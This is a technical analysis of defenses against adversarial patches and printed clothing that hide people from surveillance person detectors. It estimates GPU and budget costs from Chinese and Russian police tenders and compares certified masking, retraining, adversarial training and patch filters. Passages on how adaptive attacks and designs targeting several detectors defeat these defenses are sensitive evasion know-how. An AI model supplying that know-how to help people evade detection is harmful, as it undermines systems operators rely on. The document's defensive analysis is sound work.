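At five frames a second each, 1,000 streams produce 5,000 frames a second. Xiang and colleagues used eight RTX A4000 cards to process 25 frames a second with ten lines and images 640 pixels wide. At that rate, the operator would need 200 such groups, or 1,600 cards. The defense runs the detector 41 times per frame, so each card in that test completed about 128 passes a second (25 × 41 / 8). An ordinary detector runs once per frame and would need only about 40 cards.

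The estimate of 1,600 cards is probably a little high for a large site, because splitting each frame among eight cards wasted some capacity. An operator with 1,000 streams can give each card whole frames instead. If that saved as much as it did in the tests with larger images, about 1,300 cards would be enough.

Newer hardware and better software reduce the number much further. NVIDIA's *Performance* lists speeds for complete DeepStream pipelines, including video decoding. One L40S server card running RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, processes 643 frames a second at 640 by 640 pixels. That is five times the speed of the A4000 in the ObjectSeeker tests, although some of the gain may come from the different detector.

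The table gives the formula's results for 1,000 streams at five analysed frames a second, rounded up to whole GPUs. These figures assume one pass per frame in NVIDIA's tests.

| GPU | Passes per second | No defense | One frame in 50, ten lines | Every frame, ten lines | Every frame, thirty lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, ObjectSeeker tests | 128 | 40 | 71 | 1,600 | 4,722 |
| L40S | 643 | 8 | 14 | 319 | 941 |
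| RTX PRO 6000, server edition | 1,037 | 5 | 9 | 198 | 584 |
| B200 | 1,448 | 4 | 7 | 142 | 418 |

Faster processors speed up the undefended system just as much, so certified detection on every frame still needs about 40 times as many GPUs. The absolute number matters too, because 14 GPUs fit in a few servers, while 1,600 would fill a small data centre.

A lighter detector would reduce the 319 cards further. PeopleNet, an NVIDIA model for finding people, runs at 1,114 frames a second on the L40S even with a tracker, so about 184 cards would be enough. However, nobody appears to have measured ObjectSeeker's certified recall with PeopleNet or RT-DETR. A fast detector that is poor at detecting partly hidden people would reduce the computing needed for the proof but also certify fewer of them.

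Larger images could instead increase the computation required. A width of 640 pixels was enough for the VOC photographs, where most objects are fairly large, but a camera overlooking a square or a car park may need 1280 pixels to find distant people. That would roughly triple the running time.

### Decoding the video

An operator may already own more GPUs than detection alone requires, because it also needs them to decode video. Most frames in a compressed video record only the changes from other frames, so software generally has to decode the whole stream even if it analyses only five frames a second. GPUs decode video on separate circuits from those that run neural networks.

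An older benchmark, NVIDIA's *DS Performance*, shows that decoding can be the bottleneck. With the same light detector and 30 frames a second, a data-centre GPU of the A100 generation handled 157 streams in the newer H.265 video format but only 92 in the older H.264 format. At that rate, 1,000 H.264 streams would need 11 GPUs, no matter how few frames the detector analysed. In NVIDIA's *DeepStream Performance*, the smaller T4 card handled 64 H.265 streams but only 39 H.264 streams.

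The fastest pipeline that NVIDIA lists for the L40S handles 2,969 frames a second. If decoding can go no faster, 1,000 streams at 30 frames a second need 11 cards for decoding but only eight for detecting people, which leaves some detection capacity free. Checking one frame in 50 would take 14 cards, only three more than decoding already requires. Certifying every frame would still take more than 300 extra cards.

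### Cost per stream

Server prices in public tenders give a rough estimate of the cost of an installed GPU. *视频图像解析算力扩充* (2026), a tender for more video-analysis capacity from the police in Shanghai's Pudong district, set a limit of 2.4 million yuan for eight analysis servers and one storage server. The analysis servers could therefore cost at most 300,000 yuan each, or about $44,000. If each has six accelerator cards, as the city's police bureau required for similar machines, that is at most about $7,400 per card.

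The next table uses rounder, slightly higher assumptions. Each L40S costs $10,000, including its share of a server, and lasts five years. It draws 500 watts, including its share of the server and cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. One card then costs $2,438 a year, including $438 for electricity.

| 1,000 streams at five frames a second | GPUs | Purchase | Electricity per year | Total per stream per year |
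|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 8 | $80,000 | $3,500 | $20 |
| One frame in 50, ten lines | 14 | $140,000 | $6,100 | $34 |
| One frame in 50, thirty lines | 27 | $270,000 | $11,800 | $66 |
| Every frame, ten lines | 319 | $3.2 million | $140,000 | $780 |
| Every frame, thirty lines | 941 | $9.4 million | $412,000 | $2,300 |

Prices vary widely by country and year, so the ratios between rows are more reliable than the dollar figures. The processor that needs the fewest units in the earlier table may not give the lowest bill, because a B200 costs several times as much as an L40S.

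Electricity is less than a fifth of the total cost, but the amount of power could itself be a problem. Certifying every frame with ten lines takes about 160 watts per stream, continuously. The Beihai police's *北海平安城市三期2026—2028年运维服务项目*, a maintenance tender from a city in southern China, lists most of its cameras at about 20 watts. The defense would use about eight times as much power as the camera it protects. Checking only one frame in 50 would raise the total power for detection from 4 watts per stream to about 7.

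### Costs that stay the same

Detection is a small part of what a camera network costs. The operator also pays for cameras, poles, network lines, decoding, storage and repairs, and none of these grows with the number of passes. If detection makes up a share d of the whole bill and the defense multiplies its cost by m, the whole bill grows by a factor of

1 + d × (m − 1)

Olcott (2026) reports in the Financial Times article *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* that the town of Yaodu in Sichuan province budgeted 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour and raises alerts. This comes to about $757 per camera.

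Suppose a system with 1,000 cameras costs the same per camera, including $80 for the GPUs that run ordinary detection. Certifying every frame with ten lines raises the purchase price from $757 to $3,867 per camera. Detection then costs 40 times as much, and the whole system about five times as much. With thirty lines, the whole system costs about 13 times as much. Checking one frame in 50 with ten lines adds $60 per camera, or 8%.

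The percentage increase is even smaller over the life of the system, because running costs are large. The Beihai police lease 2,390 network lines for 2,600 cameras in housing estates and another 965 for cameras at schools. They also require two resident engineers, monthly cleaning, and someone on site within 40 minutes of an urgent fault.

Two other tenders, both from Shanghai's Jiading district, give prices for such work. The district police budgeted 3.63 million yuan for a year of upkeep on part of their video network (*嘉定区公共安全视频监控联网平台（2026年度运行维护项目）*, 2026). The town government of Huating budgeted 6.5 million yuan to rent a complete system for about nine months, including cameras, servers and maintenance (*嘉定区公共安全视频监控建设联网应用（华亭镇地区）*). For an operator already paying this much, a few extra GPUs are a minor expense, but several hundred would still be a major one.

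### How many streams cities analyse live

Applying the formula to every camera in a city would usually overstate the computing needed. An undated hardware specification by Shanghai's police bureau covers at least 40,000 points that capture faces and another 40,000 that capture vehicles. But for its own units, the bureau specified live analysis of only 500 video streams, on five servers with at least six accelerator cards each. The city's 16 district branches send results from their own systems, so the number of streams analysed across Shanghai is higher.

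At the required minimum, each card in the Shanghai servers handles about 17 streams, while an L40S could run RT-DETR on 128 streams at five frames a second. The Shanghai servers do more work, because they also extract features and attributes from faces, bodies and vehicles. Their accelerators may also be slower, and the specification doesn't state how many frames a second they analyse.

This extra work makes the defense look less expensive in relative terms. Suppose that finding people takes half of the servers' computing. Certifying every frame with ten lines would then multiply the total by 1 + 0.5 × 40 = 21, requiring 105 servers instead of five. At Pudong's maximum price, the cost would rise from 1.5 million yuan to 31.5 million. Certifying one frame in 50 would require seven servers and cost 2.1 million yuan.

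Local budgets are closer to the second figure. Olcott reviewed 12 Chinese tenders for surveillance upgrades and found budgets from just under 1 million yuan to about 10 million per district. Certified detection on every frame of 500 streams would cost three times as much as the largest of these upgrades. A district could probably afford two extra servers.

Shanghai's transport authority has a much larger network, with more than 50,000 video streams gathered on one platform, according to its project specification *上海市交通行业视频监控共享综合应用平台（2026年升级改造）项目建设需求*. Analysing them all live at five frames a second would take about 390 L40S cards without a defense and 15,900 with ten lines on every frame. But being on the platform only makes a stream available to watch, and much of this video may never pass through a person detector.

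Moscow spent a modest amount on servers for a network of this kind. In 2019, a company won a 1.15 billion ruble ($18 million) contract to supply the servers for the city's facial recognition system (The Moscow Times, 2019). The city planned to have 160,000 cameras by the end of that year, so the contract came to about $113 per camera. Even if finding people took only a tenth of the computing, certifying every frame with ten lines would make the servers cost five times as much.

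The Russian government expects the country to have 5 million cameras by 2030, all connected to AI systems, according to Biometric Update's *Russia spends 1B on video surveillance purchases*. Analysing five frames a second from each camera would take about 39,000 L40S cards, or 1.6 million if ObjectSeeker checked every frame with ten lines. The government estimated that developing its national video-processing platform would cost almost 2 billion rubles, about $22 million. At $10,000 each, that would buy only 2,200 cards, too few to analyse every stream live even without a defense. The cameras or regional systems would have to do most of the analysis.

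### When the camera does the detecting

Beihai already works largely this way. The police are expanding their platform to 9,322 channels, but only 322 of them carry video for the platform to analyse. The cameras on the other 9,000 send pictures they have already selected, mostly of faces and vehicles.

This greatly reduces the computing needed at the centre. The Beihai police require only 20 GPUs comparable to the T4 for 6,200 new channels. The platform must process 16.8 million additional pictures a day, or about 2,700 per channel. A video stream at five frames a second would produce 432,000 frames a day, 160 times as many.

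Only the camera then detects people. If a printed pattern prevents it from detecting the wearer, the camera sends no picture, and a certified defense on the server has nothing to check. The operator has to run the defense on the camera or send more of its footage to the server.

Running the defense in the camera is hard. Five frames a second with 41 passes each requires 205 passes a second for one stream. NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer designed for robots and other devices away from a data centre, runs RT-DETR at 96 frames a second, less than half the speed needed. The newer Jetson AGX Thor reaches 208, just enough for one camera, but it can draw up to 130 watts, far too much for a camera that uses 20 watts in total.

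Checking one frame in 50 is more realistic. With ten lines, the average rises from five passes a second to nine, and a camera with some spare computing capacity could spread the extra passes over the ten seconds between checks. With thirty lines, the average rises to 17. The main obstacle may then be a manufacturer that doesn't let the operator change the camera's software.

Alternatively, each camera could send the server one complete picture every ten seconds. For Beihai's 9,000 picture-sending channels, the server would receive 900 pictures a second and make 41 passes on each. This would take about 58 L40S cards, costing roughly $580,000. The lines should have enough capacity, since the police lease at least 20 megabits a second for most sites. But the cards would be a large addition to a platform that needs only 20 smaller GPUs for its current expansion.

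Some Chinese authorities are keeping their old cameras and replacing the servers that collect video from them with "AI PCs", which analyse it locally. Olcott reports that this also reduces their cloud computing bills. A local machine such as NVIDIA's small DGX Spark computer runs RT-DETR at 192 frames a second. It could analyse 38 streams without a defense, or 21 if it checked one frame in 50 with ten lines, but it couldn't certify every frame of even one stream.

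### Spending on larger models

Operators pay for extra computing when it adds a capability they want. Olcott describes a nationwide effort in China to add language and vision models to surveillance systems. Hikvision, the country's largest maker of video surveillance equipment, sells products that let police search recordings with a phrase such as "a woman wearing a red hat". Its previous system needed a matching picture to retrieve footage automatically. According to a Hikvision salesperson, the new AI cameras cost up to three times as much as older equipment.

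In central China, Xuchang's police bureau (2026) budgeted 2.62 million yuan for video-investigation equipment, including machines for searching large amounts of footage quickly. Police in another Shanghai district issued *交通治堵大模型设备采购* (2026), a tender for large-model equipment to reduce traffic congestion. In Russia, leaked Kremlin budgets for 2024 to 2026 included at least 11.2 billion rubles (over €111 million) for a platform that gathers data from automated video analysis, according to the investigative news outlet VSquare.

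A large model can take far more computing per image than a detector. NVIDIA's *AI Inference* lists a benchmark result of 79 tokens (fragments of words) per second for Qwen3-VL on eight B200 GPUs. NVIDIA explains elsewhere that this model has 235 billion parameters and accepts both images and text. Eight such GPUs would normally produce thousands of tokens a second, so the figure almost certainly counts whole requests instead.

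Each B200 then handles about ten requests a second, compared with 1,448 RT-DETR passes. One request takes as much GPU time as about 147 of those passes, more than the 121 that ObjectSeeker makes on a frame with thirty lines.

Using the large model to examine one picture from each of 1,000 streams every ten seconds would require 11 B200s. Running ObjectSeeker at the same interval would require about three more with ten lines, or nine more with thirty. An operator who can afford the large model can therefore also afford regular certified checks.

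Surveillance products may need much less computing than this benchmark suggests. The models inside cameras have to be far smaller than Qwen3-VL, and the benchmark uses questions about product listings, which may take longer to process than a short question about a video frame. An operator can also run a large model only for searches and doubtful alerts, but a certified check has to run regularly even when nothing seems wrong.

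Budgets also remain tight. Analysts estimate that Chinese authorities spent 300 billion yuan on the first generation of the network, and the tenders Olcott reviewed suggest much smaller sums for the current upgrade. Some local governments have delayed or missed payments to suppliers, and some are reluctant to replace all their cameras at up to three times the price of older ones. They would be even less likely to accept a system that costs five times as much to certify every frame. A check every ten seconds would add only 8%, but it would have to compete for funding with features police can use every day.

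## Retraining on published designs

An operator can also keep its hardware and rely on the detector's vendor. Whenever a new pattern becomes known, the vendor retrains the detector on pictures of people wearing the pattern and sends customers the new version. The retrained network still makes one pass per frame, so it runs at the same speed. However, it comes with no proof of robustness, and its value depends on how well training on old patterns prepares a detector for new ones.

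### Preparing an update

The vendor first needs the pattern. A copy of the published image may be enough, but many researchers also release the code that produced it. The vendor can run that code against its own detector to get a pattern closer to what an attacker targeting that detector would print. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports that one pattern took about 3.5 hours on a consumer graphics card.

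The vendor then puts the pattern on people in the training images. Bayer and colleagues did this with COCO photographs and YOLOv10, a recent fast detector. Each labelled person had a 25% chance of receiving a pattern, which was placed at random inside the person's box and scaled to between 75% and 90% of the box's shorter side. The original boxes are still correct, so nobody has to relabel the images.

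The 25% is a compromise. If too many people in the training images carry the pattern, the detector may treat it as part of a person and report someone wherever it appears. If too few do, the detector doesn't learn to cope with it. *PBCAT* warns that if the pattern is always in the same place, a detector can use it to locate the edges of the bounding box.

Retraining on clothing designs requires more realistic images than a flat square pasted on a photograph. Zhang and colleagues designed their shirt and trousers by rendering the pattern on a three-dimensional figure from different angles, shifting the pattern slightly on the body to allow for different builds. A vendor could make training images the same way, adding folds and changes of light.

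Grainy night-time images probably belong in the retraining data as well. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) found in tests on image classifiers that adding noise to the images raised the success rate of existing patches against one common network from 7% to about 30%.

After retraining, the vendor checks the detector on ordinary footage, where it should find as many people as before without more false detections. The vendor should also film people wearing the printed design, because a pattern pasted into an image never looks quite like one on a real garment. If the results are good enough, the vendor releases the new version as a software update.

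### Ad-YOLO and the "patch" label

Known patches can be easy to spot. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) describes a simple classifier, trained on 500 attacked and 500 clean photographs, that told them apart with 90% accuracy. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) describes a defense that looks for signatures, which are features typical of existing patches. It worked against an existing patch until the researchers adjusted the patch to leave no signature, and the detector missed the wearer again.

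Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, built this kind of recognition into the detector. Their Ad-YOLO is YOLOv2 with one extra label, "patch", so it can detect both a person and the pattern on their chest. The extra label adds one number to the output for each candidate box, or 845 numbers for an image of 416 by 416 pixels. The rest of the network keeps its structure, so the extra computation is negligible.

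The researchers made their training patterns with the Thys method, first against YOLOv2 and then against three successively retrained versions of it. Twenty runs produced 200 patterns. They used 160 for training and held back 40. On photographs that the detector hadn't seen in training, average precision for people was 78.7 with the training patterns and 77.8 with the 40 held back. On photographs without patterns, it fell slightly after retraining, from 88.1 to 86.9.

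The protection seems to carry over almost completely, but the 40 patterns weren't very new, because they came from the same method and the same four detectors as the other 160. Ji and colleagues note that patterns made against the same detector differ little. A new attack on Ad-YOLO itself is better evidence. It left average precision at 80.3, compared with 33.9 when the researchers attacked plain YOLOv2.

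Later tests by other teams were much less favourable. *PBCAT* rebuilt Ad-YOLO on Faster R-CNN and attacked it with knowledge of the defense. Average precision was 39.0, barely above the undefended detector's 37.3. The change of detector may explain part of the difference from the earlier results, but so could a stronger attack.

In an experiment that closely resembles a vendor's update, Zheng and colleagues retrained Ad-YOLO on their own collection of 94 types of patch. Average precision rose by 6 to 8 points, to between 71 and 79, against five attack methods represented in the collection. They also tested two designs from outside the collection. Average precision rose only from 18 to 22 against an "invisibility cloak" pattern, but from 8 to 38 against the T-shirt design that Xu and colleagues published in 2019.

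The second gain is large, but the detector still does badly, with a score of 38. The collection isn't the only reason, since two patch filters retrained on the same images scored between 64 and 73 on these designs.

### How much carries over

Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, measured the difference between known and new patterns most directly. They retrained YOLOv5 on ordinary photographs and an equal number with patches, using 50 patterns in all. The patches covered 25% to 30% of the image, and the researchers counted missed objects of every kind, not only people.

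| What the patch shows | Objects missed before retraining | Objects missed after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 52.5% | 17.8% |
| Patterns used in training | 62.1% | 16.2% |
| Fresh patterns made against the retrained detector | – | 58.8% |

Retraining the detector on published patterns made those patterns almost harmless, but a new attack restored nearly all of the evasion. The detector also got much better at finding objects behind random noise, yet its miss rate was 41 points higher with the new pattern than with noise.

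Even the result for known patterns may overstate how well retraining works. On images with those patterns, the retrained detector's average precision was 75.5, far above its 46.8 on ordinary images. The detector may have used the patch as a clue that an object was there, or the test may have included images from its training.

On ordinary images, average precision, the usual measure, fell only slightly, from 65.8 to 65.5, when a box needed a 50% overlap to count. But the share of wrong detections rose from 25.6% to 29.1%, which could mean noticeably more false alarms for an operator with thousands of cameras.

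Over several rounds, Bayer and colleagues made new patterns against the latest detector and then retrained it. Average precision on ordinary images stayed within a point of the original 59. Detectors from later rounds generally resisted patterns better, but new patterns still did more damage than plain grey squares of the same size. The researchers conclude that this kind of training isn't enough by itself.

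An update can also undo an earlier one. In the same study, each detector trained on only the newest three patterns did worse against the previous round's patterns than its predecessor had. Keeping all the old patterns in the training images helped. A vendor therefore needs to keep every design it has covered and include them all in each update.

Attackers may also benefit from the cycle. Bayer and colleagues tested their patterns on 21 detectors that nobody had retrained, and in some settings second-round patterns worked better than first-round ones. An attacker could use one vendor's updated detector to develop patterns that also work better against other systems.

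A vendor that tests only on known designs may choose the wrong detector. Kumar and Agarwal trained classifiers to recognise images containing a patch. An older type of network was the most accurate, at about 99%, on patches used in training, but a vision transformer was more accurate on patches that neither had been trained on.

### Making new patterns during training

Adversarial training doesn't start from a list of published designs. The training software makes a new pattern for the detector as it currently stands, updates the detector, and then adjusts the pattern again. Researchers sometimes use the same name for retraining on fixed patterns, but the two methods have different goals:

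Fixed designs: min over θ of E_{x, δ ∈ D} [ L(f_θ(A(x, δ)), y) ]

Adversarial training: min over θ of E_x [ max over δ of L(f_θ(A(x, δ)), y) ]

Here f_θ is the detector with internal settings θ, A(x, δ) is image x with pattern δ pasted on, y is the list of true boxes, L measures the detector's error, and E is an average. The first method reduces the average error over the collected designs D, while the second is meant to reduce the error for the most damaging pattern. Nobody can find that pattern exactly, so the software uses a short search to approximate it.

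Even a short search normally multiplies the training time. *PBCAT* avoids most of the extra time by using the same calculation in each pass to improve the detector and make the pattern more damaging, updating both at once.

The method gives each person in a training image a 50% chance of receiving a patch. It divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half where changes to the pixels affect the detector's error most. It also adds faint noise to the whole image, changing each pixel by at most 4 steps out of 255, to prepare the detector for patterns that cover far more of the body than the training patches do.

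The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision in detecting people under adaptive attacks. The researchers pasted the first kind of pattern onto photographs and rendered the other two as clothes on a computer-generated figure.

| Training | Patch on the body | Clothes with a repeating pattern | Camouflage-style clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ad-YOLO | 39.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
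| Fresh patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint noise only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Selected patch squares and faint noise (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on fresh patches alone gave no real protection, even against patches. Training on faint noise helped much more, although the noise looks nothing like a printed shirt, and combining the two worked best. A vendor that only pastes published patterns onto its training images may therefore be omitting the more useful kind of training. Larger training patches didn't help against clothing either. The researchers suspect that a large patch hides too much of the person for the detector to learn from the rest.

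PBCAT lost little accuracy on ordinary photographs, where average precision was 95.4, compared with 96.2 for the undefended detector. Training took 44 hours on eight NVIDIA RTX 3090 cards, or 352 GPU-hours. Results varied between detectors. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, average precision was 56.8 against the camouflage-style clothes but only 16.8 against the repeating pattern.

The method also needs a backbone, the part of a detector that extracts features from the image, that has already been adversarially trained. *PBCAT* left out the YOLO family because no such backbone was available for it. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used the noise-only method on YOLOv8 but replaced its backbone, because the original forced a severe trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness.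 Changing the backbone may also change the detector's speed, so the update might add computation at run time after all.

### Attackers with and without the new version

Someone who buys a shirt designed to fool a public detector is in a much weaker position than someone who can study the updated one. Training with PBCAT worked very well against the first kind of attacker. When patches made by two methods against an ordinary Faster R-CNN were tried on a version trained with PBCAT, average precision rose from 31.7 to 90.9 for one method and from 54.4 to 86.3 for the other.

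Printed clothes gave a similar result. Clothes made for the undefended detector rarely fooled the noise-trained version (the 5% figure above). Zhang and colleagues also tried clothes made to defeat a different defense, and these fooled the noise-trained detector in only 8% of images. The detector was not trained on any of these designs, so robust training may be enough for patterns already on sale, without a separate update for each design.

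Clothes made specifically for the noise-trained detector fooled it in 77% of images, but their success rate against the undefended detector was 68% instead of 96%. An attacker who doesn't know whether a site has installed the update therefore doesn't know which version to design for. They can avoid most of this difficulty by designing the clothes against several versions at once, as Zhang and colleagues did for the set that beat all nine defenses.

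A large patch can also defeat noise training. Zhang, Chang and colleagues attacked a noise-trained Faster R-CNN with a T-shirt patch that covered more of the body than the usual patch, and average precision fell to 9.6. Adding a patch filter raised it to 62, but the combined defense runs the detector four times per frame.

PBCAT might do better against printed clothes designed to attack it, but the published test doesn't settle this. The test used existing videos of people in two kinds of adversarial clothing, both designed before PBCAT existed, and the detector recognised the people in most frames.

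A vendor can't easily keep its updated detector secret if thousands of customers have a copy. Anyone who buys the same camera or software can test patterns on it, and someone who extracts the network can run the full attack.

### The price of one update

To build Ad-YOLO, Ji and colleagues trained each network on four NVIDIA V100 cards for four days, or 384 GPU-hours. Each attack run took another 24 GPU-hours. The total was about 2,000 GPU-hours, including the three intermediate detectors.

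Making patterns now takes less computing time. With a conventional method, Lee and colleagues needed 49 hours on one card for a single pattern. Their method produced 25 in 113 hours, about 4.5 hours each, by starting from the previous pattern with a new sample of images. The patterns were slightly weaker, hiding 60% of objects instead of 67%.

The following estimate uses the 3.5 hours per pattern that Bayer and colleagues report and the PBCAT training time. It covers ten patterns for training, ten new ones for testing, and three attempts at retraining. The prices and staff hours are assumptions. The price of $2 per GPU-hour is about seven times that of the L40S cards in the earlier estimate, to allow for renting hardware.

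| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Making patterns | 70 GPU-hours | $140 |
| Retraining | 1,056 GPU-hours | $2,110 |
| Printing clothes and filming | – | $3,000 |
| Labelling 5,000 test frames | 42 hours at $20 | $830 |
| Engineering and testing | 320 hours at $100 | $32,000 |
| Total | | about $38,000 |

Computing makes up only about 6% of the total. A vendor with five different detectors would spend roughly $9,000 more on computing, though testing all five would also take more staff time. Labelling is cheap because the training images already have bounding boxes, so people need to label only the new test footage.

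One update costs 38 cents per stream when spread over 100,000 streams. Four updates a year would cost about $1.50 per stream, compared with $14 for a certified check on one frame in 50. A small vendor with 1,000 streams would pay $38 per stream for each update, unless it could use a detector that someone else had retrained.

Retraining is also harder to share across sites when each has its own version of the detector, adjusted to its cameras, because the vendor has to repeat at least the last stage of training for every site. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARMOR* that a site may have only a few hundred labelled images, because each camera has its own angle and lighting and people have to label the images by hand.

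The dataset contained fewer than 1,000 images of cars seen from above. Software used the existing bounding boxes to black out the background and place patches of random pixels on the cars. A final stage added the original photographs so that the detector wouldn't learn to report anything that wasn't black.

Against adversarial patches, the detector's confidence (on a scale from 0 to 1) was up to 0.32 higher than with competing defenses. On ordinary images it stayed above 0.90. This suggests that a site could improve its detector without collecting published designs, although the result may not carry over to people, who vary far more in shape and posture than cars seen from above.

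### From publication to the cameras

The computing need not cause much delay. With enough cards, a vendor can make the patterns in an afternoon and retrain the detector in about two days. If two engineers do the 320 hours of work in the estimate, the update is ready after roughly four weeks. An operator that installs updates every three months then waits another six or seven weeks on average, which brings the total to nearly eleven weeks. Installing updates monthly would shorten the total to about six weeks.

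Attackers can move faster than the updates. T-shirts with the Thys pattern were on sale less than a week after the paper came out. Under the assumed schedule, a buyer would have about three weeks before the first cameras were updated, and more than two months at a typical site that updates quarterly.

Cameras that run their own person detector may take even longer to update. In Beihai, the new detector would have to be installed on each of the 9,000 cameras that send only selected pictures, and manufacturers may no longer support the older models.

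The schedule also starts only when someone publishes the design. If its maker keeps it private, the vendor has nothing to copy until an operator notices, probably from a recording, that a detector has missed someone.

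## Filters that find and blank out patches

An operator that can't wait for a retrained detector can put a patch filter in front of the old one. The filter examines each frame once, marks the pixels that seem to belong to an adversarial pattern and paints over them. The detector then makes its usual single pass on the edited frame. The filter needs no change to the detector, and some filters work with many detectors.

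A filter estimates the patch's location once and blanks out that area, whereas certified masking tries many regions in turn. A correct estimate removes most or all of the pattern before the image reaches the detector, but a wrong one leaves the pattern intact.

### Filters that learn what patches look like

Liu, Levine and colleagues built an early filter of this kind, described in *Segment and Complete* (2021). They trained a network to mark every pixel that belongs to a patch, using about 50,000 images with patches made to attack Faster R-CNN. They then trained it on new patches they made to fool the network itself.

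A further step fills gaps in the marked area, on the assumption that the patch is a square of one of a few known sizes. The software tries every position for such a square and blanks out each one that nearly matches the marked pixels:

d(M, S) / s² ≤ γ

Here M is the set of marked pixels, S is a possible square of width s, and d counts the pixels on which the two differ. The software starts with γ at 0.1 and raises it if no square qualifies. At γ = 0.1, the blanked area is certain to cover the whole of a patch 100 pixels wide if the marking network gets at most 1,000 pixels wrong. This proof covers only the gap-filling step, and nothing limits how many mistakes a new pattern can cause in the marking network.

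On COCO, average precision for ordinary images was 49.0 with and without the filter. A patch 100 pixels wide reduced it to 14.4 without the filter and 45.0 with it. Under the strongest adaptive attack the researchers found, the score with the filter was 44.0. Most of that resistance came from training on patches designed to fool the marking network, since the score was 18.7 with neither this training nor the gap-filling step.

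Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, left out the labels that show where the patches are. Their network multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1, and it learns from the detector's mistakes on the result:

min over ξ of E [ max over p of L(f(x′ ⊙ g(x′; ξ)), y) ]

This resembles adversarial training, but it adjusts the parameters ξ of the masking network g and normally leaves the detector f unchanged. The pattern p targets both networks at once, so g trains against an attacker who knows about the masking.

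On INRIA, a standard set of pedestrian photographs, the strongest attack reduced YOLOv3's average precision from 87.4 to 0. The filter restored it to 88.3, but the researchers had retrained the detector along with the filter. When they left the detector unchanged, the score was 83.0 on ordinary images and 82.0 under a weaker attack, so adding the filter to an existing detector lowered ordinary accuracy by about four points. On COCO, where the detector was also unchanged, the filter lowered the score on ordinary images by only 0.3 points and raised the score under attack from 26.1 to 46.8.

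The filter and detector together took 24 milliseconds per INRIA image on an NVIDIA V100 card, or 41 frames a second. On COCO they took 204 milliseconds.

### NutNet: blanking out what a network can't copy

A filter trained on known patches may miss new ones. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *I Don’t Know You, But I Can Catch You*, avoided using adversarial patches in training altogether. Their filter, NutNet, is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. It is meant to copy ordinary scenes well and everything else badly:

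1. Cut a frame of 416 by 416 pixels into 1,024 blocks, each 13 pixels wide.
2. Rebuild each block separately.
3. Mark the blocks whose copies differ from the originals by more than a set amount on average.
4. Within those blocks, paint over the individual pixels that differ by more than a second threshold.

An autoencoder trained only on ordinary pictures tends to learn to copy any input. The researchers therefore also pasted random noise onto some training pictures and trained the network to return noise for them. NutNet has only about 5,000 parameters, compared with more than a million in the *Segment and Complete* network.

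With YOLOv3 on INRIA, the Thys attack reduced average precision from 96.1 to 20.6, and NutNet restored it to 83.7. On ordinary images, NutNet lowered the score by one point, and the average loss across detectors was 0.4%. In the researchers' videos of people with printed patches, the Thys pattern hid the person from YOLOv2 in 83.0% of frames without NutNet and 0.7% with it.

The filter can't restore what the patch covers. When the patch's sides were two-fifths as long as the diagonal of the person's bounding box, NutNet raised average precision only from 2.3 to 34.4. A plain grey square of the same size gave 33.4. NutNet had removed nearly all of the pattern's effect, but part of the body was still hidden.

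For patterned clothing, a lot depends on how closely the filter's mask fits the clothes. If it followed their outline exactly, the wearer would look like someone dressed in plain grey, whom a detector might well find. A ragged mask that extended over the head and legs would hide more of the person. Lin and colleagues also tried adding a second network to fill in the masked area, which raised average precision by about four points but cut the speed by more than half.

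### PatchBlock: a filter for small devices

In *PatchBlock*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) designed a filter for devices with little computing power. It runs on the device's CPU and leaves the graphics processor free for the detector.

PatchBlock slides a window about 50 pixels wide across the image and measures how strongly the pixel values in each piece depend on those in neighbouring pieces. This dependence is unusually high in adversarial patches. PatchBlock then repeatedly splits the set of pieces. Unusual pieces end up alone after few splits, which lets PatchBlock select roughly the most unusual 1%. It simplifies these pieces mathematically, keeping 85% to 90% of their information, instead of blanking them out.

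On INRIA, the Thys attack reduced YOLOv4's detection score from 100% to 14.28%, and PatchBlock restored it to 92.86%. These percentages match 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have been very small. In ImageNet classification, a patch reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 79% to 3%, and the filter restored it to 69%.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the loss on ordinary images as minimal but give no figure. As published, the method seems to alter the most unusual pieces of every image, whether or not the image contains a patch. They report no adaptive attack.

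PatchBlock is slow for live video. It takes 0.33 seconds per INRIA image on a laptop, 0.78 on a Jetson AGX Orin and 1.38 on the smaller Orin Nano. Processing five frames a second allows 0.2 seconds per frame. At the speed NVIDIA lists for RT-DETR on the AGX Orin, ObjectSeeker's 41 passes with ten lines would take about 0.43 seconds. PatchBlock would therefore take longer than ObjectSeeker on that device, but it has the advantage of leaving the graphics processor free.

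PatchBlock's measured energy use was 15.8 joules per batch, compared with 48.9 for Jedi, the filter that searches for disordered pixels. If a batch contains two to four images, as the paper suggests, that is four to eight joules per image. At five frames a second, PatchBlock would use 20 to 40 watts per stream, at least as much as a typical camera in Beihai uses.

### The delays compared

Lin and colleagues measured the speed of several defenses on street scenes from KITTI. The table converts their results into computing-time multipliers, with two exceptions. PatchBlock's range comes from its own tests with image classifiers and assumes that the filter and the model run one after the other. The figure for redrawing comes from a separate NutNet test on INRIA.

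| Defense | Cost multiplier |
|---|---|
| Smoothing of sharp changes in pixel values | 1.06 |
| NutNet | 1.09 |
| NutNet with redrawing | about 2 |
| Segment and Complete | about 2 |
| PatchBlock | 3.1 to 6.5 |
| Jedi | roughly 30 |
| ObjectSeeker | roughly 100 |
| Adversarial Pixel Masking | unknown (24 ms with the detector) |

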